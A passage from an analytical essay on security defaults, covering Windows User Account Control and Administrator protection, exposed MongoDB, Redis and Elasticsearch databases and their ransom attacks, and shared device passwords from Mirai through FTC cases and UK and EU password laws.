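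Users had been asking since the first Vista tests for a way to add their own programs to the list. Some had to click through the same prompt every day for a program they needed at work. Microsoft refused. Russinovich explained that if Microsoft allowed this, developers would stop fixing their software, and their installers, which the user approves once anyway, would add the program to the list.

The early test version drew fierce criticism, much of it from people who liked the new default. In comments on DeVaan's post, they objected that any program already running could silently turn User Account Control off, and many asked for just one more prompt when someone changed the setting. DeVaan argued that this was not a vulnerability, because the malware would already have to be on the PC, and that User Account Control was not a security boundary.

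### Failure with users, success with developers

Microsoft may have been able to relax the prompts because they had succeeded in putting pressure on developers. The evidence supports this reading better than the alternative, that the prompts failed as a check on users and Microsoft gave up on them.

DeVaan's trial gives only weak support to the first reading. People who saw fewer prompts picked up no more malware, but both groups still got a prompt when an outside program requested administrator rights. The trial tested only the extra prompts for Windows' own settings, which were unlikely to stop much malware anyway. DeVaan also gave no group sizes, and a small trial could easily miss a modest difference. The lab study is better evidence that the prompts were a poor check, at least with Vista's wording.

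Microsoft kept the prompts for outside developers' programs and refused the exemptions that customers wanted most, losing some goodwill. It could have dropped the prompts for everyone if it had concluded they were useless, so its choices fit Russinovich's account of their purpose much better than a general loss of faith in them. The earlier history also fits his account, since standard accounts had been available for years without persuading developers to support them, and the number of offending programs fell once every customer's programs started with standard rights.

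Some developers felt little pressure to fix their programs. When Windows redirected a program's writes, it showed no prompt or error, so the developer was unlikely to hear about the fault. Russinovich admitted that prompts did not encourage Microsoft to improve Windows either, and mainly led users to click through a dialog that most did not read. Microsoft did rework parts of Windows so that standard users could do more, but it exempted much of the rest from prompts.

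Under the Windows 7 default, which few people change, attackers could misuse the exempt programs to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Russinovich had argued that this default was no less secure than Vista's, because malware could get around either setting. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, disagreed in January 2026, because most routes to administrator rights on Vista still showed the user a prompt. A public collection now lists 81 techniques for getting past User Account Control, and malware regularly uses known ones.

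Some people at Microsoft came to agree. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a member of a Microsoft security team posting as spoofy (2025) wrote that auto-elevation had "introduced a huge hole in the Windows security model".

### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Under Microsoft's replacement, Administrator protection, the user's programs still run with standard rights. When the user approves an administrative task, Windows starts the program in a separate, hidden administrator account with its own files and settings, and it destroys the full token when the program ends. Depending on how the PC is set up, the user approves with a face, fingerprint or PIN, or with a click. Microsoft has removed almost all auto-elevation, so people will see more prompts than on Windows 7, though spoofy expects many fewer than on Vista.

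| System | Rights with which the first account's programs start | When Windows shows a prompt | What approval gives the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | Full administrator | Never | Not applicable |
| Windows Vista | Standard | For any administrative task | Full rights in the same account |
| Windows 7 default | Standard | Mainly when an outside program wants full rights | Full rights in the same account |
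| Administrator protection | Standard | For nearly any administrative task | Full rights in a separate hidden account |

The separation blocks most of the known ways around User Account Control. Microsoft tested 79 of them, and according to spoofy the new design fully or partly blocked all but one. A Google Project Zero researcher examined test versions of the new design at Microsoft's invitation and found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, all of which Microsoft has since fixed. One was a quirk the researcher had known about for years, but it became practical to exploit only because of the new design.

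Old software is again the main obstacle. Developers have long been able to assume that a program will find the same files and settings whether or not it runs with administrator rights, and now they can't. Microsoft warns them, for example, that a document saved from a program with administrator rights will by default go into the hidden account's folders, where the user may not think to look. Microsoft also advises against using the feature on PCs that need Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs. That rules out many software developers, whose habits Microsoft most needs to change.

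The release of Administrator protection has been slow. In January 2025 spoofy wrote that it would eventually become the default. Neowin's *Microsoft delays an important Windows 11 25H2 feature for office PCs* reported that Microsoft had postponed it after listing it in the September 2025 update. It came out in an optional update in October, but by December 1 Microsoft had disabled it because of a compatibility problem with an application. Microsoft brought it back for testers in March 2026, off by default, according to *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)*. A later test version added a switch for it in the Settings app, according to Windows Report's *KB5079492 (Dev) & KB5079491 (Beta) Bring Administrator Protection Toggle*.

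The general release began on August 27, 2026. The feature is again off by default in Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), and the instructions for enabling it are for organizations that manage their PCs centrally. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 feature history for 2026* lists it in the September update, still off, and mentions no change in October or November. So it does nothing yet for people who never change their settings. Microsoft is willing to turn on other protections for them. It announced in *MC1465669* that from October 2026 updates might turn on memory integrity, which guards the core of Windows, on PCs that pass a compatibility check.

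Microsoft also lowered its security claims for the feature. While the feature was withdrawn, Microsoft's documentation described the separation as a new security boundary, and the company promised to fix any reported security bugs. In the August release notes, Microsoft says it does not classify the separation as a formal boundary, but gives no reason. The label affects how Microsoft handles bugs. Google Project Zero recalls that Microsoft no longer prioritized fixing ways around User Account Control once the company stopped treating it as a boundary.

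### What a platform's owner needs

Changing a default this way requires one organization to control the default in every new copy. Sendmail's developers lacked that control, since NetBSD kept distributing an older version for months after the developers had closed relaying by default. An application developer who disliked User Account Control could not build a version of Windows without it, and could at most tell customers to turn it off, using a setting that Fathi admitted was hard to find. But the change came only with a new version of Windows, so PCs that stayed on XP kept the old default. A platform's owner can also change copies already in use with an update, as Microsoft later did with AutoRun and Office macros.

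The platform's owner must also control something other developers need. Windows decides which access token a program gets, and legitimate developers cannot bypass that decision. Microsoft used this control to give developers a reason to stop requiring administrator rights. A program that required them had inconvenienced only the few XP customers who had given theirs up, but under Vista it inconvenienced every customer. Without redirected writes, far more old programs would have failed on the first day, and more users would have turned User Account Control off.

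Finally, the owner must put up with complaints, most of them about other companies' software. Anderson's account implies that a vendor can best withstand complaints after winning its market, and Microsoft had done that long before Vista. Few customers could leave, so it could annoy nearly everyone, but a Microsoft reseller commenting on the Windows 7 plans did have a customer who wanted to switch to Apple because of the prompts. Microsoft resisted other developers' complaints but gave in to users within three years. It has been more cautious with Administrator protection. It withdrew the feature over a single compatibility problem and, almost two years after spoofy's post, still leaves it off by default.

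## Databases without passwords and change after mass attacks

Like Microsoft, the makers of MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch could change the default settings in each new release, but for years they mostly didn't. Web developers adopted all three databases in large numbers in the 2010s, and anyone who could connect to a typical copy could read or delete everything in it. Most of the changes to the defaults came after attackers had begun to abuse thousands of copies at a time.

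Two settings control who can use a database. The first is the network address it listens on. A database that listens only on "localhost" accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, while one that listens on every address accepts them from any machine that can reach it, which may include every machine on the internet. The second is authentication, which determines whether a program must prove its identity, such as with a password, before it can do anything.

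Listening only locally and requiring a password can each keep strangers out of a database. But an owner who needs to reach the database from a second computer may make it listen on every address, which leaves it unprotected if it has no password. A password would still protect it after that change.

### Why the makers left them open

Older databases already had safer defaults. John Matherly, founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, pointed out in *It's the Data, Stupid!* (2015) that MySQL and PostgreSQL accepted only local connections and required some form of authorization.

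The designers of the newer databases expected them to run on private networks. Redis, for example, keeps data in memory so that a website can fetch it quickly. According to *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores* (Fiebig and Feldmann, 2016), such programs belonged in an isolated part of a company's network, where it was reasonable to leave out security features for the sake of speed and simplicity.

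The makers also wanted people to be able to try their databases quickly. Salvatore Sanfilippo (known as antirez), who created Redis, explained this in slides (antirez, in *Redis Security*). A new user could start the server without a configuration file, and it would work right away. With stricter settings, the user's web server might be unable to connect, or Redis might not start without a password.

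In a 2015 post, antirez defended the open default at more length. The documentation warned that Redis was totally insecure if exposed to outsiders, and he reckoned that 99.99% of its uses were in protected environments, so security features would add complexity for the sake of very few people. He admitted that he favoured users who knew what they were doing over those who had not read the manual. His percentage describes how people intended to use Redis, though, and he acknowledged that many copies were on the internet because nobody had bothered to protect them.

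In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* (2017), MongoDB's security chief, Ottenheimer, attributed the database's wide adoption to easy installation. In a post earlier that year, Ottenheimer described attacked databases as systems that users had left insecure.

Assuming a private network is risky because a test system can end up in production. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes a pattern that the makers of Elasticsearch had seen too many times. People build a test system on a local network with sample data, so they don't secure it. The project then attracts interest and money, and eventually the test system goes into service with its original settings.

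### MongoDB's slow change

A redistributor fixed MongoDB's default before its maker did. In March 2011, McCallum changed the MongoDB package for Fedora, a version of Linux, so that the database listened only for local connections (*make mongod bind to localhost by default*). Eleven months later, a user named Shtylman asked MongoDB's developers to make the same change in their own Debian package (*mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*). The request got two votes from other users, and a similar one by Nakano got three. Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected so few votes, since people rarely complain about access they don't need.

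In September 2013 the developers added a configuration file to their public code that made MongoDB listen only locally, but they kept releasing copies without it. From version 2.6 to version 3.4, according to MongoDB, the safer setting applied only to the official packages for two families of Linux, so people who got the program another way still had the open default. The developers also kept updating the older 2.4 series, and Matherly found that a release from April 2015 still listened on every address. Fedora's safer setting did not last either. In a 2015 mailing-list thread, *MongoDB Security & Defaults*, someone asked for the default to go back to localhost.

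In July 2015 Matherly found nearly 30,000 copies of MongoDB on Shodan that required no authorization and held 595 terabytes of data. Van Scheppingen's *Secure MongoDB and Protect Yourself From the Ransom Hack* reports that researchers at Saarland University had found around 40,000 easily accessible servers earlier that year. About 40% of the copies Matherly found were running version 1.8.1, which was already very old, and changes to new copies could not protect them.

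Matherly had thought that the new default might solve the problem. But Dissent (2015) reported in *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* that the number of open copies had risen by December, and many of them ran the recent version 3.0. Matherly took this to mean that people were overriding the safer default, or upgrading while keeping their old configuration files. Both probably happened, but some of those people may have just kept the default settings, because version 3.0 was still open by default outside the official packages.

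Attackers began wiping these databases around New Year's Day 2017. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) puts the total at 200 databases at first, 2,000 by January 3, 10,500 by January 6 and 27,000 by January 9. The attackers, who needed no skill, looked up open databases on Shodan, connected, deleted the contents and left a note demanding between 0.1 and 1 bitcoin, then worth about $91 to $909.

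Victims who paid hardly ever got their data back. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that rival attackers were replacing one another's ransom notes, so a victim could not tell who had the files, if anyone did. Researchers later found that the attackers had erased the data without copying it. One group had collected 70 payments totaling about $6,220, very little compared with the damage.

A second, much faster wave followed at the end of the summer. SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* reports that it hit more than 26,000 databases in under a week. The first wave had taken nearly a month to reach 45,000, according to Paganini (2017) in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*. Some owners lost their data again because they had restored it without securing the database.

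Version 3.6, released late in 2017, made every new copy accept only local connections by default, however people obtained it. The change was already in a development version when Ottenheimer announced it on September 8, less than two weeks after the September attacks began. January's attacks are therefore a likelier cause than the September ones, which SecurityWeek presented as the reason. The January attacks don't explain the whole shift, since MongoDB had changed its main packages before anyone attacked on this scale. But its other packages had stayed open by default for more than three years, and MongoDB changed them within a year of the first wave.

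Authentication never became the default in self-managed deployments of MongoDB. In TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), MongoDB's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, said that if people turned on networking without authentication, "we can't help you at that point". Users still have to turn on access control themselves, according to *Role-Based Access Control in Self-Managed Deployments* in MongoDB's current manual. They cannot turn it off on Atlas, the version that MongoDB hosts for its customers, according to MongoDB's *Enable Access Control on Self-Managed Deployments*.

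### A year of measurements

In the autumn of 2015 antirez, tired of reports about minor flaws in Redis, published a serious attack on it himself, which he had worked out in a few minutes. He showed that an outsider could use the configuration command of an open copy to gain control of the whole computer. Attackers copied the method at once, and he then added errors to the instructions.

In February 2015, Fiebig and Feldmann happened to start saving the daily counts published by the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for badly configured machines. They followed Redis and memcached, another program that keeps data in memory, for a little over a year. Shadowserver counted a server as exposed if it replied to a request for its status. With these programs, a reply usually meant that an outsider had full access. The researchers also ran smaller scans, and their results closely matched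 Shadowserver's.

Until early November, the number of exposed Redis servers grew by an average of 62 a day. Between November 7 and January 3 it fell by 30,575, and within one month of that period it fell to less than a third of its earlier level. It then began to rise again by 109 a day, a rate that would have returned it to its old peak in about nine months.

The timing suggests that the attack and the news about it caused the fall. The numbers levelled off probably only a few days after the post. Fiebig and Feldmann date the post to October 25, almost two weeks before the levelling off, but it contains a login record from November 2. The steep fall began around November 12, when programming news sites picked up the story. Memcached is a useful comparison because the attack did not work on it. Its exposed servers increased by about 170 a day over the whole period, to almost 200,000, with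 no lasting fall in November.

Fiebig and Feldmann concluded that administrators remember a severe security problem for about a month, but their counts don't show that anybody forgot. The owners who closed their servers may have kept them closed while newcomers who had never heard of the attack installed open ones. In that case, reminding existing owners would do little good, and changing what newcomers install would work better.

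Some of the sharpest changes in the number of exposed memcached servers came from single companies. In February 2016 the researchers contacted a web host that had exposed servers at long runs of neighbouring addresses, which suggested that one administrator or one configuration was responsible. The host acted, and at the end of the month the worldwide count fell by about 29,000 in two days, roughly as many servers as the whole Redis scare had closed. A week later about 27,000 reappeared, and the host closed them again without being asked.

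### Protected mode and Elasticsearch 8.0

Redis remained open by default after the scare. Before the scare, antirez had put a localhost setting in the sample configuration file, but he doubted it would help much, because someone who found that a second computer couldn't connect would delete the line and restart, reopening Redis.

His next attempt, protected mode, arrived with version 3.2 in 2016. If the owner has set neither a password nor a listening address, Redis carries out commands only for programs on the same computer. Programs on other computers can still connect, but they receive only an error message that explains the danger and lists four ways to proceed, including setting a password. He hoped users who understood the refusal would be less likely to remove the protection blindly.

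A few months after the release, antirez reported in his slides that only 3 of the 2,429 copies of version 3.2 visible on Shodan were open to outsiders. These copies belonged to early adopters, however, and two years later he found "tons" of exposed copies of version 4.0, although fewer than of version 3. He learned that the makers of some virtual machine images (ready-made copies of a whole system) had turned protected mode off because it annoyed people. Users of those images might not know that they included Redis. He concluded that a safe default that is trivial to disable prevents some percentage of incidents but does not make them rare.

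Elasticsearch changed its defaults later and went further. Before version 8.0, released in early 2022, owners had to turn on authentication and encryption themselves, and Elastic had made the necessary features free only from version 7.1. A new installation of version 8.0 creates its own password, encryption keys and certificates when it first starts. Elastic points out that a password shared by every copy would have given users a false sense of security. Kibana, the program most people use to view the data, connects with a code that Elasticsearch prints at the first start, so users can skip most of the configuration.

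| Database | A new copy originally | A new copy now | Password by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Accepted commands from any address | Accepts connections only from the same computer | No |
| Redis | Accepted commands from any address | Accepts commands only from the same computer until the owner changes the settings | No |
| Elasticsearch | Required no password | Creates its own password and encrypts connections | Yes |

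It is harder to attribute Elasticsearch's new default to attacks. Readers of KrebsOnSecurity reported ransom notes in Elasticsearch databases in January 2017, but the default changed with version 8.0, five years later, and Elastic explained the change by describing a test system that is later put into service. If an owner upgrades from an earlier version or has already chosen security settings, Elasticsearch keeps the existing configuration.

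### How the old settings survive

Containers are a major reason open databases persist. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and it normally has its own private network. A database that listens only locally can be reached only from inside its container, so even its owner's other programs can't connect to it from outside. People who build container images therefore often make the database listen on every address, which removes MongoDB's only default protection, whereas a default password would have remained in place.

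An exposed database can be attacked within hours. In June 2021 the developer of a news reader moved its MongoDB database into a container made with Docker, the most popular container software, on a server with an active firewall. Docker added a network rule that let outside traffic past the firewall. According to NewsBlur (2021), the new server went into use at 6:10 p.m., and at 9:35 p.m. an automated attacker deleted about 250 gigabytes of data. The database had no password because the developer had relied on the firewall. The site recovered because the old server, shut down only hours earlier, still had nearly all the data. In a more recent forum thread, *Self hosted MongoDB breached and encrypted*, someone describes putting MongoDB 7.0 in a container behind the same kind of firewall and finding a ransom note after a nap.

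Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, looked for published container images that run MongoDB without a password and have it listen on every network address. A search covering three months found 763 on Docker Hub, the main public library of images. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000. Such an image is harmless until someone connects it to the outside network, as the commands in many tutorials do. Morag also found a tutorial for attackers on a criminal forum, whose writer promised $600 a day to people who could copy, paste and click.

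Cloud companies spread old settings too. Matherly found that most open MongoDB instances ran on rented cloud servers, and guessed that providers seldom updated their ready-made images. Paganini's site blamed hosts whose one-step installation put MongoDB directly on the internet without an easy way to secure it. Wiz's *RediShell* (2025) reports that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from a container image and that the official image still requires no password.

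### How many are still open

Far more databases are visible online than are open to outsiders. In early 2026, Morag, of the security firm Flare, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers on Shodan, but only 3,100 gave outsiders unrestricted access. Shadowserver's *Open MongoDB Report* identifies the open ones by requesting a list of databases from each server its scanners find. A server that returns the list is not using authentication. The first sample entry in the report's documentation is a server with a database named READ_ME_TO_RECOVER_YOUR_DATA.

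Ransom notes had replaced the data on 1,416 of the 3,100 open servers. Morag suggests that some owners of the remaining 1,684 may have paid the ransom. But attackers hit all of Flare's decoy servers within days, so many of the 1,684 may have been new servers or other researchers' decoys.

Matherly's 2015 count of 30,000 open copies also came from Shodan, so the number has fallen by about 90%, even though MongoDB never required a password. The safer listening address explains part of the drop. The hosted version may also have contributed, and attackers must have driven many neglected servers offline.

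Redis has not improved in the same way. Wiz, another security firm, counted about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet in October 2025, of which about 60,000 had no authentication. The peak in Fiebig and Feldmann's data cannot have been much above 45,000. But many more people use Redis now, and Wiz does not explain its count, which may include servers in protected mode that have no password but reject outside connections. Flare and Wiz both sell services for finding exposed systems, so they benefit from alarming figures, but Flare's count is easier to trust because it shows that about 98% of the visible MongoDB servers were not open.

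### Why owners did not act sooner

When attackers wipe a database, its owner suffers much of the harm, unlike the owner of an open mail relay. Anderson's externality argument implies that database owners would therefore protect themselves, but tens of thousands did not.

Before 2017, owners who left a database open usually suffered no harm. antirez recalled that curious strangers might look around an open copy of Redis but mostly did nothing more. Then, in nine days, attackers wiped 27,000 MongoDB databases, more than a quarter of the vulnerable copies by SiliconANGLE's upper estimate of 99,000. Until those attacks, an owner who judged the risk by experience would have been roughly right.

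Many owners also had little to lose. DBTA's *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB* says that most of the unsecured copies were probably for testing or development. Where the data did matter, it often belonged to other people, so leaving a database open created an externality. A thief took 10 gigabytes of private information from the open database of CloudPets, which made internet-connected toys, and one of the 2017 ransom cases involved the records of hundreds of thousands of patients.

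Others did not know they had a problem. The NewsBlur developer had checked that the firewall was on. Victor Gevers, a researcher who helped victims of both ransom waves, told SecurityWeek that many organizations were unaware of the breach. Warnings seem to have achieved little. A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity claimed to have warned thousands of owners. Fewer than 1% replied, and of those who replied, perhaps one in a hundred secured the database. Taken literally, that is less than one database secured for every ten thousand warnings.

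### What attackers can change

Mass attacks lead some owners to close their servers to the internet, as the fall in exposed Redis servers showed, but this does not help people who install the program after the news has died down. The attacks can also embarrass the maker into changing the default, which has a lasting effect on new installations. MongoDB and Redis, however, changed only the network address on which the database listens by default. Users then had to choose to expose a database, but those who chose wrongly were still unprotected.

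Mass attacks require that attackers can profit and can find victims easily. Shodan had made open databases easy to find for years before the ransom notes appeared. Attackers profited from open Redis servers by using them to mine cryptocurrency. In 2018 the security firm Incapsula found signs of infection on 75% of the open Redis servers it examined.

The damage must also be obvious to someone who can fix the setting. A deleted database stops a website within minutes, whereas a mining program may only slow the server. The infected copies of Redis were all still open when Incapsula found them. This may partly explain why the number of open MongoDB servers has fallen so much while Redis has apparently done worse, although the two programs differ in other ways too.

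Finally, the new default must still be on in the software the user installs. Redis's developers could not stop other people from publishing images without protected mode, and MongoDB's local-only setting does not suit containers. Elasticsearch's password requirement is more robust because it still protects the database after someone opens it to the network, but an image builder can turn that requirement off too.

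## Default passwords on devices, enforcement cases and outright bans

Elasticsearch creates a different password for each new copy, but for years many makers of home routers, cameras and video recorders gave every unit of a model the same one. Although these devices require a login, their default is in effect permissive, because the password is in the manual and anyone who owns one unit can log in to all the others.

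Giving every device the same password made the devices cheaper to produce and support. The factory could load identical software onto every unit and print one manual, and support staff could tell any caller how to log in. With unique passwords, the factory has to generate one for each unit and make sure the label on the case matches.

Many device companies also sell software they did not write. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes how chip makers supply a bundle of software that device companies rebrand and often fail to check. A login left in the bundle can then appear in products from several companies.

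Buyers gave manufacturers little reason to improve their defaults. Sellers advertise routers as "plug and play", and as Censys points out, many people assume that nothing needs changing if the connection works.

### The Mirai botnet

In 2016, three men whose company claimed to protect Minecraft servers from floods of traffic built Mirai, a botnet designed to cause such floods. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) follows it over seven months, partly through records of its attempts to connect to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

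Mirai carried a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory logins for cameras, video recorders and routers. An infected device contacted random addresses and, wherever it found a login prompt, tried 10 random pairs from the list. If one worked, the attackers' server installed Mirai on the new device, which began looking for others.

Mirai makes ten guesses per visit from a list of 62 logins, and an exposed device gets many visits. If the device's login is on the list and Mirai is equally likely to pick any pair, the chance of success is 10/62, or 16%, for one visit and 1 − (52/62)²⁰, or 97%, for at least one of 20 visits. A random password of eight lower-case letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possibilities, so the 200 guesses made in 20 visits would almost certainly fail. A unique password therefore stops this attack even if the owner never changes it.

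Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and held between 200,000 and 300,000 in September. It peaked at 600,000 in late November. The late surge came after a new version began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage routers remotely, so the factory passwords were probably responsible for something closer to the September figure. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein attributes all 600,000 infections to Mirai's password list, but the paper he co-wrote does not support that.

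On October 21, Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that ran DNS servers for many large websites, and people had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues matched 71% of about 107,000 attacking addresses to Mirai, so other machines may also have taken part. They think the attackers were targeting gaming services such as PlayStation, which used Dyn's servers, and that the wider outage was incidental.

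The owners of the hijacked devices lost very little, and the makers had already been paid. Mirai was designed to hide itself, and most infected devices used less than 250 bytes a second to search for others, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect anything, except perhaps during an attack. Restarting the device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the device could soon be infected again.

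The losses fell on people other than the devices' owners, often in other countries. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. This is the externality Varian described, on an international scale, because a Brazilian law requiring safer cameras would have protected Americans more than Brazilians.

### Paying for harm or banning the sale

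Liability and legal prohibition affect a maker's decision differently. Suppose a company is about to sell a million cameras. Unique passwords would cost 10 cents a camera, or $100,000, and cameras with a shared password would eventually do $5 million of damage to strangers. (These numbers are invented.)

If separate passwords would cost a company $100,000 and a shared password could cause $5 million in damage, a company that is merely liable for the damage and cares only about money will keep the shared password unless it expects at least a 2% chance of having to pay. When the law bans shared passwords, an inspector can buy two cameras, find that they have the same password and stop sales of the model before anyone is hurt.

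Liability can cover faults that no legislator thought of. For example, a ban on shared passwords wouldn't stop a camera with a unique password from showing its video to people who never log in. That was roughly the problem in the first of three cases brought by the FTC, which can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

### TRENDnet, ASUS and D-Link

TRENDnet sold cameras for home security and baby monitoring and advertised them as secure. In January 2012 a hacker posted links to live video from nearly 700 of them, showing babies asleep and adults going about their day. In 2013 the FTC alleged that faulty software, including a password setting that did not work properly, had left some cameras open to anyone who had their internet address. TRENDnet settled under an order that barred it from misrepresenting its security and required a security program with outside assessments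 every two years for 20 years. The company also had to tell customers about the fault and help them fix it.

The case against ASUS, settled in 2016, was more directly about defaults. The FTC alleged that every ASUS router came with "admin" as both username and password, and that a feature for sharing a disk over the internet opened the disk to everyone online by default, without explanation. Hackers had reached the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. The settlement required ASUS to run a security program with independent audits for 20 years and to notify customers about updates.

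In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link over its routers and cameras. Among other faults, it alleged that D-Link had built the username "guest" and the password "guest" into its camera software. TRENDnet and ASUS had settled with the FTC, but D-Link contested the case in court.

WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* reports that Judge James Donato dismissed three of the FTC's six counts that September. He dismissed two deception counts because they gave too little detail. The third alleged that D-Link's poor security was unfair in itself. American law allows the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. According to JD Supra, the FTC had not identified anyone who had lost money or whose sensitive data had been exposed, and the judge held that putting customers "at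 risk" was not enough.

In its cases against TRENDnet and ASUS, the FTC could point to customers who had been hacked. D-Link's routers had been hacked too: Antonakakis and colleagues found them among the devices Mirai had infected. But a Mirai infection mostly hurt people other than the router's owner, and the FTC had based its unfairness claim on the risk to D-Link's own customers. Shared passwords are so persistent because most of the harm falls on others, which also makes it hard to show that the buyer was injured.

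The judge suggested a way around this. Cooke reports in *Court trims FTC complaint asserting deception and unfairness claims* that the judge thought buying a device that was not reasonably secure would "likely be in the ballpark" of substantial injury, and that the claim would have been stronger if the FTC had tied it to D-Link's advertising. On that theory, customers are injured because they paid for security they did not get. The theory is harder to use against a maker that promises nothing about security.

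The three remaining deception counts went ahead, and D-Link settled in 2019. It agreed to a software security program that included testing products before release, and to outside assessments every two years for 10 years. Its lawyers stressed that the settlement included no finding of liability (Cause of Action Institute, *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems*).

None of the three companies paid a fine. Two decades of audits is still a burden, and other makers could see from the ASUS case that using "admin" as both the default username and password might lead to an FTC case. But the FTC brought three cases in about four years, in a market with dozens of manufacturers, so most of them had little chance of being next.

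### Private lawsuits

Private lawsuits over insecure devices have met the same objection about injury, most clearly in cases about cars. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2017), a US appeals court rejected a suit by drivers who feared that hackers could take control of their cars, because the risk was too speculative. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), Jeep owners argued that they had overpaid for vehicles that researchers had shown to be hackable, but they lost because they did not support that claim with evidence. These suits did little to establish that an unexploited weakness is an injury.

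Dyn and its customers were clearly harmed, but they would have struggled to decide whom to sue. Mirai closed some of the services that can be used to identify a device remotely. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type, model or maker in only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected addresses, even with data that no ordinary plaintiff would have. A website that lost a day's sales would also have had to show how much of the attack traffic came from each company's devices, and why the maker should pay rather than the criminals.

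The court must also have jurisdiction over the defendant. The FTC first sued both D-Link's Taiwanese parent and its Californian subsidiary. The parent argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, and the Cause of Action Institute reports that the FTC then dropped it from the case. The FTC could continue only because D-Link had an American company selling its products. When a small overseas seller ships a camera directly to the buyer, there may be no American company to sue.

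Liability therefore works best when the maker's own customers suffer a loss that a court recognizes, and when they can trace it to a company that the court can order to pay. The ASUS case met these conditions fairly well, but the attack on Dyn met hardly any of them. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes some of the rules for injured consumers.)

### What the bans require

California passed the first of the main password laws, SB 327, which took effect in January 2020. It requires makers of connected devices sold in the state to include "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own preset password or if the user must create a new login before first use. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the law, but customers cannot sue under it, and it sets no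 penalty of its own.

In June 2020 the European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, a security standard for consumer devices. Its first provision requires each password to be unique to the device or chosen by the user once the device has left its factory state. A second provision requires makers to generate preset passwords in a way that resists automated attacks. The standard is voluntary, but several governments have built on it.

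Britain turned the standard's password provision into law. The details are in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), regulations that took effect on April 29, 2024. A password must be unique to each product or defined by the user. If it is unique, the maker must not:

- number passwords in sequence, such as "password1" and "password2";
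- base them on public information;
- derive them from serial numbers or similar identifiers, unless it uses an accepted form of encryption or keyed hashing, which mixes in a secret;
- make them guessable in some other way that good industry practice would not accept.

Without these conditions, a maker could satisfy the word "unique" by using each device's serial number as its password, and an attacker who worked out the pattern could generate every device's password.

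The rule does not apply while a product is in its factory state. *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* explains that a maker may therefore still use a shared password for the first login, as long as that password only lets the owner set a proper one. The paper describes this as practical, though not ideal. Some products are exempt, including desktop computers and medical devices that have their own regulations.

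A maker that meets the relevant provisions of EN 303 645 automatically complies with the British password rule. Britain now also accepts products that hold certain Japanese or Singaporean security labels. Australia's standards closely follow the British ones, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs. A company that sells in several of these countries can therefore use one design.

The EU took a less direct route. Since August 1, 2025, its radio equipment rules have required wireless devices that connect to the internet to avoid harming networks, and many of them also to protect personal data and guard against fraud. The rules themselves do not mention passwords. The detail is in a set of standards called EN 18031, and authorities presume that a maker who follows them complies. The European Commission made an exception for passwords. If a device lets its user choose to have no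 password at all, the maker loses that presumption and must show in some other way that the device is secure. (The EU Cyber Resilience Act will extend security duties to software more generally.)

| Rule | What it requires of passwords | Who must comply | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 327 | Reasonable security, which a unique password or a forced new login satisfies | Makers of devices sold in California | Suits by public lawyers |
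| EN 303 645 | Unique to each device or chosen by the user | Nobody, unless a law or customer requires it | None |
| UK regulations | Unique to each product and not guessable, or chosen by the user | Makers, importers and distributors | Orders to stop sales or recall products, and large fines |
| EU radio equipment rules | No fixed wording; EN 18031 gives the detail | Makers, importers and distributors | Withdrawal from sale, and penalties set by each member state |

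### Enforcement in Britain

The IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024) gives the maximum British penalty as £10 million, but the Act allows a higher maximum for the largest companies, 4% of worldwide revenue. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is the regulator. Its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* explains that the office can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and that disobeying an order is an offence. Makers and importers must also investigate possible compliance failures themselves.

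So far OPSS has mostly given advice. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* records more than 100 product assessments and more than 200 checks on makers' policies for handling reports of security flaws. It describes the year's work as supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement". OPSS's list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 includes actions on toys, foaming soap and an Ethernet cable, but none under the password regulations. Its lists for the previous 18 months have no category for connected devices.

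OPSS may have found that companies fix problems once it contacts them, or it may have checked too few products to find the worst ones. Its report does not give the share of devices that failed, which would help decide between these possibilities. OPSS did publish the failure rate for toughened glass. None of the 28 manufacturers it inspected could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance, and it issued nine notices prohibiting supply.

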